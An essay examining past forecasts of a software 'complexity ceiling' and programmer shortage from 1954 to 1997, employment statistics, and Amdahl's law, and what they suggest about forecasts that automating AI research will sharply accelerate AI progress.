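# Past forecasts of a software complexity ceiling and what they imply for automated AI research

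## What a complexity ceiling is and why old forecasts of one matter now

A complexity ceiling is a supposed limit on the size or intricacy of the programs that people can build and keep working. From the 1950s to the 1990s, experts repeatedly forecast that software would reach such a limit, or that there would be too few people to write all the programs needed. The phrase "software crisis" stuck as a name for the claim that software is late, costly and unreliable because demand and complexity have outgrown the ability to produce it.

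These forecasts matter again because many AI researchers now expect AI systems to take over programming, then the rest of the research that produces AI, and they expect AI progress to speed up sharply as a result. People who doubt this usually point to a bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or the slow human checking of machine-written code. Both camps are making claims about what limits technical work and what happens when a limit is removed, and software has about seventy years of history that bears on those claims.

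### Three claims under one name

Talk of a software crisis conflated at least three claims. The size claim is that beyond some number of parts and connections, no team can finish a program or safely change it afterwards. The reliability claim is that teams can finish large programs but cannot remove enough errors for anyone to depend on them. The third claim, the programmer bottleneck, is that the number of capable programmers limits software output.

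The early documents separated these more clearly than later retellings did. *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969), the report on a 1968 NATO conference, put "problems of scale", "problems of reliability" and "personnel factors" under separate headings. *Crisis, What Crisis?* (Haigh, 2010) reproduces a longer list that two later historians drew from the same report. Besides scale and a labour shortage, that list includes excessive ambition, bad cost estimates, weak project management and skimped testing. Most of the extra items are complaints about how people ran projects, which better management could fix, so they are not evidence of a ceiling.

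The claims can even conflict. According to Haigh (2010), in *Dijkstra's Crisis*, a 1972 lecture by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra did more than the conference to spread the language of crisis. Dijkstra complained that the field employed large numbers of mediocre programmers, and he wanted a small corps of mathematically trained engineers instead. That is close to the opposite of complaining about a programmer shortage, so showing that the workforce grew does not answer it.

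Different evidence counts against each claim. Working programs many times larger than a forecast limit refute a claim about size. Headcounts and wages are evidence about the programmer bottleneck, though a shortage can end either because more people become programmers or because each programmer gets more done. Reliability is harder to judge, since what counts as reliable enough depends on the use, and there is more than one way to achieve it. Randell (2018), in *Fifty Years of Software Engineering*, recalled that the 1968 discussions prompted Dijkstra and others to work on proving programs free of errors. Randell instead worked on designing programs that people could usefully rely on despite undiscovered bugs, an approach that, where it works, overcomes the limit without removing the errors.

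### Bottlenecks, dissolved and displaced

A bottleneck is the stage that limits the output of a whole process. Suppose a café has fifty customers an hour at its morning peak and a coffee machine that makes thirty cups an hour. The machine is the bottleneck, and hiring a second cashier would not increase sales. The owner then buys a machine that makes eighty cups an hour.

If the cashier can take a hundred orders an hour, every customer now gets a coffee and the café sells fifty. The bottleneck has dissolved, meaning that it no longer limits output. If the cashier can take only thirty-five orders an hour, the queue moves from the machine to the till and the café sells thirty-five cups, a sixth more than before, although the new machine is nearly three times as fast. The machine has displaced the bottleneck, meaning that another stage of the work now limits output.

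A forecast that the café could never sell more than thirty cups an hour would be wrong in both cases, and so would a salesman's promise that the new machine would nearly triple sales.

### The forecast about AI research

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the work of building better AI models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes its main stages. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. They design experiments, which includes writing and debugging code and collecting data. They run the experiments, sometimes across many machines, and watch for failures. Then they analyse the results, which feed into the next ideas. Programming happens mostly in the design stage, though every stage involves some. AI R&D also includes running the long training runs that produce finished models and testing those models.

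The forecast, in its simplest form, is that AI will take over coding and then the other stages of AI R&D, producing AI that is better at this work and so speeds up the next round. Progress would accelerate sharply as the rounds repeat. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) set this out in detail in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, where "intelligence explosion" means an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Their co-authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies trying to automate AI R&D.

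They focus on software because a company can use an improved model for R&D almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers, but Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, one such company's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. After full automation, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would multiply that workforce a hundredfold over months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

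The same authors name four frictions. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Experiments need computing power, and training needs data. Some tasks may resist automation. Some processes take time, especially training runs, which can last three months or more. The authors think the loop could overcome all four, but they call the evidence preliminary and mixed, and say empirical data are lacking on the tasks that may resist automation.

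The coding part of the forecast has largely come true inside the leading companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's model, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026. The same document describes large remaining gaps in judgement, meaning the choice of which goals to pursue. The closest thing to an outside measurement of the effect on overall progress is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit evaluator to which Anthropic gave access. According to the summary in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI automation is probably most of the reason the faster pace has lasted.

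### Amdahl's law

How much does a whole job speed up when a tool speeds up part of it? The standard answer comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued against building machines out of many processors working side by side. About 40 per cent of the instructions that computers executed went on housekeeping, the management of data, and this seemed to have to happen one step after another. Extra processors could share the rest of the work but would leave the housekeeping as slow as before. Amdahl's paper contains no equation, but engineers now write the argument as one:

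speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the tool affects, and s is how many times faster the tool makes that part. If the job used to take one unit of time, the untouched part still takes 1 − p and the improved part takes p/s. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new time.

If half of a ten-day job is coding (p = 0.5), a tool that makes coding ten times faster cuts that half from five days to half a day. The other five days remain, so the job takes five and a half days and goes about 1.8 times faster. Even if the coding took no time, the job would still take five days, so it can never go more than twice as fast. Hill and Marty (2017), in *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, give a matching example in which the part being sped up takes 75 per cent of the time and the limit is four.

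| Share of the job affected (p) | Part goes 2× faster | Part goes 10× faster | Part goes 100× faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

If AI speeds up only half the job, making coding a hundred times faster instead of ten times faster adds little to the overall speed. Applying a tenfold speedup to nine tenths of the job instead of half raises the overall speedup from 1.8 times to 5.3. So the disagreement about AI is mainly over p, the share of the work that it speeds up. People who expect a sharp acceleration expect AI to spread from coding into the other stages until p is close to one and the formula no longer imposes much of a limit. Doubters expect that some share of the work will not get faster.

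The formula assumes that the job stays the same, but it often changes. People with a faster tool take on work they would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic gives the example of more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026 to reduce one class of errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a human four years. The formula doesn't count this extra work. But work that nobody found worth doing without the tool was presumably worth less than the work they did do. A tool can also lengthen the part of the job it doesn't speed up. As Claude produced more code, human review of that code became a new bottleneck at Anthropic, the same kind of displacement as in the café example.

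Any estimate of how much AI speeds up research must therefore specify what is getting faster. Coding uplift is how many times faster a person produces code with AI than without it. Researcher uplift is how many times faster a researcher would have to work at everything to match the gain from AI. R&D speed-up is how many times faster AI progresses overall, after counting computing power and every other input. The three can differ widely. Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that doubling the overall pace of progress at Anthropic implies a researcher uplift of around ten.

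### Why the history cuts both ways

Amdahl's paper opens with a failed ceiling forecast. Amdahl complained that for more than a decade "prophets" had said the single computer had reached its limits and only many computers working together could bring real advances. Amdahl conceded that it is hard to foresee how engineers will get past a bottleneck, since "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks." But engineers had got past each one so far, and Amdahl expected this to continue.

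Single processors kept getting faster for nearly forty years. Then, in the mid-2000s, as Hill and Marty recount, the main processor makers hit a technological wall and turned to the multiprocessor designs that Amdahl had wanted to avoid. By 2017 a single processor core was about twenty times slower than it would have been if performance had kept doubling every 18 months from 2003. Forecasts of a limit on single processors had been wrong for decades before a limit of roughly that kind arrived.

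Software has a mixed record too. Randell separates packaged programs, which companies sell to thousands or millions of customers, from large one-off systems built for a single customer. The packaged programs have often reached a quality and sophistication far beyond anything that worried people in 1968. Some one-off systems still fail in much the same ways as those of 1968 did.

This history can support the people who expect acceleration. Experts identified real limits on programming but did not foresee how others would get round them, and today's experts who treat computing power or human judgement as fixed limits may be making the same mistake. It can also support the doubters, because toolmakers kept speeding up one part of the work and the whole job gained less than they had promised. Fred Brooks, who had managed a troubled IBM software project, explained this by separating essential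 difficulty, which lies in the problem itself, from accidental difficulty, which comes from the tools used to express a solution.

The optimistic reading supports less than it may seem to, because a failed ceiling forecast shows only that progress continued, which it can do for decades at a steady rate. The pessimistic reading also has a gap, because no earlier tool could do the whole job, even in principle. A compiler, which translates a programming language into machine instructions, cannot decide what to build. Chan and colleagues make a related point about feedback: better chips have long helped engineers design better chips, but the share of the work AI would do in producing its successor may be new.

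Several kinds of evidence can help show which reading fits. The written forecasts, from 1954 to 1997, come first because they show what experts predicted and how firmly. Even Naur and Randell warned that their report "tends to understress the achievements of the field". Employment figures test the claim about a programmer bottleneck, and measurements of code test the claim about size. Productivity data on languages, tools and reuse can show how much of a tool's gain carried over to the whole job, while case histories of very large systems are the most direct evidence on reliability. Current evidence comes from experiments and surveys on AI coding tools and from observations inside AI companies. The company evidence is the most relevant but the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic, for example, redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Economic models link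 faster coding to faster research, and their results depend heavily on how easily extra labour can make up for scarce computing power.

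## What was forecast: the written record from 1954 to 1997

Most of the well-known warnings about software were complaints about the present, combined with pessimism about the future. Few included a figure and fewer included a date, so they are harder to check than their reputation suggests. The earliest were about the supply of programmers. In the late 1960s people also began to warn about the size and reliability of software, and in the 1990s they again warned of a programmer shortage.

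### Counting programmers, 1954 to 1967

In June 1954 Wayne University in Detroit hosted the first conference on training people to work with computers. Ensmenger and Aspray recount in *Software as Labor Process* that several speakers compared the number of mathematicians with doctorates in the United States, only 2,000 in 1951, with the 2,000 to 4,000 jobs that computing already offered. People in the field also expected the annual demand for programmers to double. A speaker from General Motors described "a universal feeling that there is a definite shortage" of technically trained people.

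The comparison makes sense only if programmers have to be mathematicians, which most people in the field then believed. Computers were mainly scientific instruments, and businesses used only 5 per cent of them. As business computing grew, the belief weakened. A review of 1950s research on selecting programmers found no significant relation between a mathematics degree and job performance.

Training capacity, like the qualification, was not fixed. A 1954 estimate put the combined teaching capacity of all the computer manufacturers at 2,500 student-weeks a year. Three years later, the System Development Corporation alone gave its own staff more than 10,000 student-weeks in a comparable period. It was writing the software for SAGE, the American air-defence system, and could not hire enough trained programmers.

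In 1961 Robert Patrick wrote in the trade magazine *Datamation* that a "gap in programming support" was likely to widen for some years and then narrow, as quoted by Ensmenger and Aspray. His forecast of a temporary shortage was more cautious than much of what followed. In November 1966 *Business Week* ran an article headed "Software Gap: A Growing Crisis for Computers", which contains the first published use of "software crisis" according to The Computer Boys, a website on the history of programming. The article was about the shortage of programmers, so the phrase originally referred to that shortage and only later to programs that were too big or too unreliable.

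The most quoted number dates from 1967, when a study by AFIPS, the American federation of computing societies, estimated that there were 100,000 programmers and an immediate need for at least 50,000 more. *Fortune* ran the headline "Help Wanted: 50,000 Programmers" and reported that competition had made programming probably the best-paid technological occupation in the country. Some service bureaus in New York gave work to inmates of Sing Sing prison and promised them permanent jobs on release. Ensmenger and Aspray take the AFIPS figure from a 1968 article about choosing a private programming school and do not explain how AFIPS arrived at it.

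A year after the AFIPS study, a group of researchers on computer personnel complained of "growing hordes of programmers" with no professional standards. Both complaints could be true if the shortage was of good programmers. An early study had suggested that exceptional programmers were ten times as efficient as average ones, and employers took the ratio seriously. If the forecast was about good programmers, employment figures can't settle whether it came true. They can show whether companies filled 50,000 posts, but not whether enough of the new people were exceptional, and the industry never agreed on what made a programmer qualified.

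### Garmisch, 1968

The NATO conference of October 1968 brought more than fifty people from eleven countries to Garmisch, Germany. The proceedings, edited by Naur and Randell, contain few dated forecasts. They record a much more divided meeting than its reputation suggests, since it is known as the occasion when the experts agreed that software was in crisis.

The nearest thing to a forecast was an invitation to extrapolate from past growth. Robert McClure had charted the amount of code that manufacturers supplied with successive computers since the mid-1950s. The growth was steep enough to need a logarithmic scale, which ran from 5,000 to 10 million lines. The editors invited readers to extend the chart to 1975 and to speculate about how many systems programmers that would take. Alexander d'Agapeyeff, who led a software company, asked a similar question about European computer manufacturers.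 Such a company often had fewer than 50 programmers in 1958 and probably had 1,000 to 2,000 by 1968, and d'Agapeyeff asked how many it would need in 1978. He didn't give an answer, but another decade of growth at the same rate gives 20,000 to 80,000 programmers at one company.

Alan Perlis, the keynote speaker, came close to stating the assumption behind such sums. He argued that the field had to assume its goals would keep growing, without counting on a new theory or new tools to move labour and costs onto a much lower curve first.

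Nobody at Garmisch named a maximum size for a program. Edward David of Bell Labs complained that there was no theory for calculating one, whereas information theory gives the capacity of a communication channel. He reported from experience that people underestimated the effort by a factor of 2.5 to 4 when a project involved new concepts, but were often within 10 to 30 per cent when it resembled earlier work. If that is right, much of the trouble with large projects came from their novelty, and a second, similar project of the same size should have gone better.

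People also argued about team size, which is another kind of ceiling. John Buxton said that small groups had written all the good systems then working, and that putting more than twenty programmers on a project was "usually disastrous". Perlis replied that the subject would die if people accepted this, and that they had to learn to build software with hundreds or possibly thousands of people.

Participants also disagreed about how bad things were. David and a colleague, A. G. Fraser, saw a widening gap between ambitions and achievements when a software failure could kill people. Ascher Opler of IBM expected errors to grow exponentially as systems grew. R. C. Hastings, also of IBM, was "very disturbed" by the gloom. He worked with many large installations running OS/360, the operating system that others at the conference kept citing as a disaster, and found that people were getting their work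 done more cheaply than ever. Ken Kolence disliked the word "crisis" because payroll and sorting programs worked well and only certain large systems were in trouble. Douglas Ross answered that healthy arms and legs are no comfort to someone having a heart attack.

McClure, whose chart was the most alarming exhibit, thought the situation was less alarming than it first appeared. McClure said that late and over-budget work was normal in research and development, and that the software industry made things worse by refusing to re-engineer last year's model. In McClure's example, users of one IBM computer had been content for years with a simple operating system, but when another manufacturer delivered a new machine with a substantially better one, its customers complained loudly because the sales office had promised them far more.

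Most of this testimony fits Fraser's account, in which programmers were making great progress but demands were growing a good deal faster. Such a gap can persist indefinitely while programs get larger and better every year. It is a reason to expect disappointed customers, but not a size beyond which programs stop working.

The guest list also limits what we can conclude from the conference. By Haigh's count, 24 of the 60 people there came from universities and 10 from corporate research laboratories. None came from an ordinary industrial company that merely used computers. More than half of the full participants had contributed in some way to Algol, a programming language designed by an international committee. They talked about OS/360 more than any other software, but apparently none of them had worked on it, except on a programming language that came with it. They were much better placed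 to judge compilers and experimental operating systems than the business programs most programmers worked on.

### Dijkstra's forecast for the 1970s

Dijkstra's *The Humble Programmer*, the lecture that made "software crisis" a common phrase, was largely a forecast that the crisis could soon end. Dijkstra blamed the crisis on better hardware. Computers had become more than a thousand times as powerful, society's ambitions for them had grown in proportion, and programmers had to use the new machines to meet those ambitions. He described a possible future in which, well before the end of the 1970s, people could use only a few per cent of the labour to build the kind of system that was then straining their abilities, and the systems would be virtually free of bugs. He acknowledged that this might seem "utterly fantastic" but defended it as a real possibility.

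Three conditions had to hold. People had to recognise the need for change, and Dijkstra thought the Garmisch conference had achieved that. The economic need also had to be strong enough. Software for a system then cost about as much to develop as the hardware, and manufacturers expected hardware prices to fall tenfold within a decade. Dijkstra argued that society would not accept the resulting imbalance, so programmers would have to become about ten times as effective, but this need alone gives no reason to think that they could.

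The remaining condition was technical feasibility, for which Dijkstra gave six arguments. If programmers confined themselves to programs whose structure a person can reason about, their choices would be easier and they would have far fewer possible solutions to search through. If they developed a proof of correctness along with the program, they would avoid most errors and save debugging time. Simpler programming languages would encourage clearer thinking. Dividing a problem cleanly into layers would make some apparently intractable problems solvable.

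The other argument bears directly on a complexity ceiling. Some people had suggested that the intellectual effort needed for a program grows with the square of its length, so that a program ten times as long takes a hundred times the effort. If so, the workforce would have to grow much faster than the programs, and would eventually fall behind. Dijkstra replied that nobody had proved such a law. He argued that abstraction, hiding detail behind a simpler interface, lets one short piece of reasoning cover a vast number of cases. With enough abstraction, effort need grow only in proportion to length.

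The 1970s ended without this revolution. Haigh relates that the mathematical methods Dijkstra favoured became steadily more marginal in software engineering from the late 1970s onward. Dijkstra may have been generalising from an unusual experience. Late in life he recalled that an early Algol compiler had taken less than three person-years, whereas IBM's Fortran was rumoured to have taken 300, but a tiny team of exceptional people had written the Algol compiler.

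Dijkstra also warned that programming would not become easy, because programmers, once freed from clumsy tools, would take on problems that were well beyond them at the time. Fraser had described the same race between ability and ambition at Garmisch. Dijkstra's warning does not depend on the missed deadline.

### Boehm's cost curve

The best-known pessimistic forecast with both a number and a date came from Barry Boehm of the RAND Corporation. In May 1973 he published a curve showing how the cost of computer systems split between hardware and software. Software's share rose from less than a fifth in 1955 to a projected 90 per cent in 1985. The curve quickly became widely accepted, and people still use it to claim that software costs many times as much as hardware.

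Derek Jones, who studies software engineering data, looked for the numbers behind the plot in the 1973 article and described his search in *Hardware/Software cost ratio folklore*, on the blog Shape of Code. The same plot appears in one volume of the US Air Force's *Information Processing/Data Automation Implications of Air Force Command and Control Requirements* (1972), a study of what military commanders would need from computers in the 1980s. Boehm co-wrote another volume of the study. Jones found no specific hardware and software costs in either the 1973 article or the Air Force report.

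A RAND report that Boehm wrote in December 1972 contains three examples of software's share of combined software and hardware spending. The Air Force estimated that it would spend three times as much on software as on hardware, a software share of 75 per cent. One military command-and-control system had $722 million of software and between $50 million and $100 million of hardware, a share of roughly 90 per cent. NASA had recently spent $200 million on software and $100 million on hardware, a share of 67 per cent. These figures all date from about the same time, so they cannot establish a trend across thirty years. For the 1955 end of the curve, Jones suspects that Boehm relied on a 1968 article by Werner Frank, which contained its own prediction of future cost ratios.

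Jones also found a formula that reproduces the curve almost perfectly:

software share (%) = 6.2 + 85.3 / (1 + e^((1965 − year)/4.8))

This is a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. It gives 16 per cent for 1955, 49 per cent for 1965, 75 per cent for 1972 and 90 per cent for 1985. The value for 1972 equals the Air Force's three-to-one estimate. Most of the rise had therefore already happened when Boehm published, and the forecast covered only the last part, from about 75 to 90 per cent. That would triple the ratio of software to hardware spending, from three to one to nine to one.

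The curve also covered less than its readers assumed. In an earlier post, *Cost ratio for bespoke hardware+software* (2019), Jones pointed out that the costs were for command-and-control systems custom-built for the US Air Force. This matters because, as Harvey Cragon explained in 1982, a program is written only once, while every installation needs its own hardware. Suppose a program costs $9 million to write and runs on a $1 million computer. With one installation, software is 90 per cent of the total cost. With a hundred installations, the hardware costs $100 million and software's share falls to about 8 per cent.

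Cragon also gave recent figures for several major groups of computer users. The ratios were much the same as Boehm's for the early 1970s, so the predicted rise had not happened. Boehm replied that Cragon had misread some points but that they agreed on the main ones. In 1983 Frank published a history of the curve called "Myth No. 1", which included fifteen plots from articles that had quoted the prediction as fact. He accepted some of the blame for starting it.

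Forecasters then moved the date to 1990. Jones fitted a trend to defence figures from a 1984 report and projected that software would take 84 per cent of the Defense Department's computing budget by 1990, but did not know whether it did. The general forecast failed, but it may have been about right for one-off military systems, since one of Boehm's three examples had already reached the predicted level in 1972.

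Even an accurate version of the curve would have been poor evidence that programming was in trouble, because cheaper hardware alone could produce it. Suppose, using the numbers from Dijkstra's lecture, that hardware and software cost the same, and hardware then becomes ten times cheaper while the cost of software stays the same. Software's share of the total rises from 50 to 91 per cent, even though programmers are just as productive and the whole system costs little more than half as much as before.

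### The shortage returns, 1994 to 1997

W. Gibbs's "Software's Chronic Crisis" (*Scientific American*, 1994) included the complaint that artisans still wrote most code by hand, using techniques they neither measured nor could repeat consistently. Ensmenger and Aspray quote this to show how little such complaints had changed since the Garmisch conference in the 1960s. The complaint is about working methods and doesn't imply any particular limit on output.

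Bruce Webster gave the plainest statement of the programmer bottleneck in *Byte* magazine in 1996. He wrote that the "real software crisis" was a shortage of capable developers for the amount of software to be developed. He expected demand to exceed supply "for the foreseeable future", making software late and poor, and said "there's nothing we can do about it". His forecast had no end date, so no later year could have proved it wrong. In 1997 the US Commerce Department published a report on the shortage of information technology workers titled "America's New Deficit". Its warning was much the same as the one given at the Wayne conference 43 years earlier, although the workforce had grown enormously since then.

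### The method behind the forecasts

The table sets out the statements that contain a figure, a date or a definite expectation.

| Year | Source | Claim | Basis | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Wayne University speakers | 2,000 mathematics PhDs for 2,000 to 4,000 jobs | Jobs against one qualification | None |
| 1961 | Patrick, *Datamation* | Gap in programming support will widen, then narrow | Judgement | "Next several years" |
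| 1967 | AFIPS | 100,000 programmers, at least 50,000 more needed | Estimate of unmet demand | Immediate |
| 1968 | D'Agapeyeff, at Garmisch | From under 50 programmers to 1,000–2,000 at one firm in ten years | Past growth, for the audience to extend | 1978 |
| 1972 | Dijkstra | Same systems for a few per cent of the labour, almost no bugs | Argument from new methods | Before 1980 |
| 1973 | Boehm | Software 90 per cent of system cost | Extended curve | 1985 |
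| 1996 | Webster, *Byte* | Demand will exceed the supply of capable developers | Judgement | "Foreseeable future" |

The shortage estimates share a simple piece of arithmetic, though hardly anyone wrote it down:

shortage = (work wanted / output per programmer) − programmers available

The forecaster assumes that the amount of work will grow while the other quantities stay fixed or grow more slowly. With the AFIPS numbers, employers want enough work done to occupy 150,000 programmers but have only 100,000. They could close the gap by hiring 50,000 more people or by using tools that let each existing programmer produce 50% more.

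The amount of work wanted is not fixed either, because it depends on price. When salaries rise, employers drop some projects that are no longer worth doing. High pay also attracts recruits and gives employers a reason to train people they would once have turned away. *Fortune* reported such a rise in pay in the same article that announced the shortage. The shortage was still a real problem for a company that could not find a programmer in 1967, since training takes time. But an estimate of unmet demand at current wages and productivity measures the pressure on both to change. Forecasting a lasting limit from it requires an argument that they will not change, which the shortage forecasts before 1997 rarely include.

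Boehm's curve has the same weakness in another form, since it doesn't allow for one program serving many customers, and its forecast was too pessimistic about software. Dijkstra criticised people who based their expectations on "smooth extrapolation of the recent past" and reasoned instead from what new methods made possible, but his forecast was far too optimistic and missed by at least as much. These are the two clearest forecasts in the record, each with a number and a year.

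### Who gained from talk of a crisis

Some historians doubt that these statements were neutral forecasts. Haigh argues that a crisis "is constructed to serve the interests of particular groups", and may look more or less real in hindsight. Dijkstra's campaign against mediocre programmers is one example. Albert Endres, an IBM researcher who attended the Garmisch conference, later said theorists had exaggerated the crisis to justify their work. Others used it to sell products and methods. Martin Boogaard surveyed such uses in a 1994 thesis, most of which went on to propose a technical solution to the crisis.

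The word "crisis" was also fashionable. Haigh lists a "crisis in machine accounting" in 1961, an "information crisis" in 1963, and a 1970 article in which Robert Head found a dozen crises in the young software industry. None of the twelve was the difficulty of building large systems.

Ensmenger and Aspray see the software crisis mainly as a conflict over labour. They argue that new programming languages, structured programming and software engineering partly reflected employers' worries about recruiting, training and managing programmers. They also warn that most of the surviving literature favours managers, and that historians know little about what ordinary programmers thought. An employer who complains of a shortage may just want more applicants at lower pay. Haigh thinks Ensmenger extends the crisis too far when he includes ordinary business computing, where few managers of the early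 1970s had heard of it.

People with something to sell can still be right, and the optimists had interests too. Hastings, who defended OS/360 at Garmisch, worked for the company that made it. The historians' criticism mainly limits what the failed forecasts can prove. The failures would show that experts are bad at predicting limits on technical work only if they came from a fair sample of experts who were seriously trying to predict. The famous statements are a poor sample, because people remembered them for being dramatic and many of the speakers were arguing for a remedy. The Garmisch proceedings are also selective. The editors arranged fragments of papers and summaries of discussion by topic, and one participant, Doug McIlroy, reportedly called the result "a triumph of misapplied quotation".

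This objection applies less to the first-hand evidence. David's figures on underestimated projects, the salaries in *Fortune* and the training programmes at the System Development Corporation describe difficulties people actually had, whatever they hoped to gain by mentioning them. They are good evidence that large, novel systems were hard to build and that experienced programmers were scarce, but much weaker evidence for the forecasters' further claim that these conditions would last.

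## Employment figures and the programmer shortage

Between 1970 and 2014 the number of people in American computing jobs rose roughly tenfold, from 450,000 to 4.6 million. *Occupations in Information Technology* (Beckhusen, 2016) compiled these figures from census data and converted the older job categories to those of 2010 to make the years comparable. Growth was fastest in the 1990s, the decade of Webster's article and the Commerce Department's report, when the total rose from 1.5 million to 3.4 million. The figures include support staff, managers and network administrators, so they do not show how many people wrote programs.

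### How many programmers there were

Counts of programmers alone come from several sources that do not quite match. AFIPS estimated 100,000 in 1967. *Computer Manpower Outlook* (Critchlow, DiCesare and colleagues, 1974), a study for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives 176,500 for 1970. If the two figures are comparable, employers added 76,500 programmers in three years, 26,500 more than the 50,000 AFIPS thought they urgently needed. Fortune (2025) gives more than 300,000 programming jobs for 1980. *Information Technology* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, includes a bureau figure for 1994.

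A household survey, which asks people about their own jobs, provides yearly figures from 2000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* tables for programmers and software developers cover full-time employees. The figures below for everyone in work in 2025 are the labour force minus the unemployed, calculated from the Bureau's *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages*.

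| Year | Programmers | Software developers | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 100,000 | No separate count | AFIPS estimate, method unknown |
| 1970 | 176,500 | No separate count | Census job categories |
| 1980 | Over 300,000 | No separate count | Press figure |
| 1994 | 537,000 | No separate count | Bureau employment estimate |
| 2000 | 689,000 | 707,000 | Household survey, full-time employees |
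| 2019 | 425,000 | 1,714,000 | Household survey, full-time employees |
| 2025 | 381,000 | 2,254,000 | Household survey, everyone in work |

The two groups together came to about 2.6 million in 2025, roughly fifteen times the number of programmers in 1970. Part of that growth reflects a change in job titles. In 1970 another 102,700 people worked as systems analysts, who turned business problems into specifications for programmers, and at small sites one person often did both jobs. Counting systems analysts in both years reduces the growth to about elevenfold.

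The way jobs are labelled also explains much of the fall in "computer programmers", whose full-time numbers halved between 2000 and 2025. The number of software developers more than doubled between 2000 and 2019. In the official descriptions, developers design software and programmers write the code, but the bureau adds that some developers also write code. The shift may mean that design became a larger part of the work, or only that employers stopped using the older title.

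The latest official count of jobs, which relies heavily on employers' reports, is lower than the household survey's figure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* gives 1,717,800 developer jobs in 2025. The gap is much wider for programmers. The Bureau's *Computer Programmers* gives 121,200 jobs in 2024, while the household survey found 325,000 people working full time under that title that year. Comparing one year from one series with the next year from the other can therefore show a large rise or fall in employment that did not occur.

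World totals are even less reliable. Many start from the number of accounts on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. In the discussion under RedMonk's *Just how many darned developers are there in the world?* (2017), one commenter noted that much corporate computing, including the programs on old mainframes, never shows up in web data. Another, Rachel Stephens, said she was an active GitHub user but "definitely not a developer". Counts based on GitHub can therefore miss some developers and include people who aren't developers, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

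Critchlow and colleagues also made a forecast for 1980, which was too low. They expected the number of programmers to grow by about 40 per cent over the 1970s, to 250,000, partly because they thought easier programming languages and packaged programs would moderate demand. If Fortune's figure is comparable, the number actually grew by at least 70 per cent. Better tools did not reduce the need for programmers nearly enough to offset the demand from new uses for computers.

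### Where the programmers came from

Employers trained many of the first programmers themselves. Between 1956 and 1961 the System Development Corporation trained 7,000 programmers and systems analysts, according to Ensmenger and Aspray, although it employed only about 700 programmers in the late 1950s. It had trouble keeping the people it trained, and other employers benefited when they left. In 1954 the speakers at Wayne University had worried about filling 2,000 to 4,000 jobs in the whole country.

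Computer manufacturers were the main source of training in the 1950s. They mostly taught their customers' staff how to operate the machines they sold, so the skills did not transfer well. In the late 1960s, manufacturers began to charge separately for courses, and customers started looking for alternatives, including running their own training.

Private computer schools had meanwhile sprung up to meet the demand. The only real entry requirements at many of them were a high school diploma, a minimum age of 18 and the ability to pay. This was the background to the 1968 warning about "growing hordes" of programmers without standards. A 1967 letter to a computing journal had complained of "narrow, semi-literate technicians". Established programmers had an interest in making such complaints, since newcomers threatened their pay and status, but the schools do seem to have been bad. Critchlow and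 colleagues mention criticism of substandard teachers and obsolete machines. They also found that only about 8 per cent of programmers at the computer sites they surveyed had graduated from such a school, so there may have been fewer of these programmers than the complaints suggested.

Various groups tried to raise standards by certifying programmers. Thousands of experienced people who would have been disqualified resisted proposals that required a degree or formal mathematics. If the proposals had succeeded, they would have created a shortage by narrowing the definition of a qualified programmer.

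Universities supplied few programmers at first. American institutions awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computing in 1970–71, about one for every 74 working programmers. But *Production and Utilization of Computer Manpower in U. S. Higher Education* found that the number of computing graduates had quadrupled in the three years to 1969–70. It concluded, only about three years after *Fortune*'s "Help Wanted" headline, that the country was now training enough people. Later surges in demand again exceeded the supply of graduates, and according to Kansas State University's *The Growth of Computing*, companies often hired students after only a course or two in programming.

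Employers also looked abroad for workers. NDTV's *IT Accounts For 4.6 Million Jobs* reported a Census Bureau finding that computing workers in the United States were often foreign-born. Companies could send the work overseas instead. By 1997 India had more than 200,000 programmers, and outsourced software development made up 41 per cent of its software exports.

Fear of offshoring also led to a failed forecast, in the opposite direction. In 1991 the consultant Ed Yourdon predicted "massive unemployment" among American programmers by the end of the decade, because foreign competitors would undercut them as Japanese carmakers had undercut Detroit. *The Decline and Fall of the American Programmer*, a later article that reused the title of Yourdon's book, pointed out that skilled staff were instead in short supply in the late 1990s, partly because so many companies needed old programs repaired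 before the year 2000. The combined number of full-time programmers and developers fell by about 15 per cent between 2000 and 2003, after the dot-com bust. But it had passed its 2000 level again by 2008, which weakens any claim that Yourdon was right but early.

### Programming without the job title

Millions of people who aren't employed as programmers also write programs. An accountant who writes a spreadsheet formula to apply a tax rate has written a small program, but employment surveys don't count accountants as programmers.

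The usual figure for end-user programmers in the United States is 55 million. It comes from Barry Boehm, who predicted in 1995 that there would be that many "performers" of end-user programming by 2005. In *The "55M End-User Programmers" Estimate Revisited*, Scaffidi, Shaw and Myers (2005) re-examined his calculation and found that he had estimated how many people would use computers at work, whether or not they programmed. They forecast that 90 million people would use computers in American workplaces in 2012, and that more than 55 million of them would use spreadsheets or databases.

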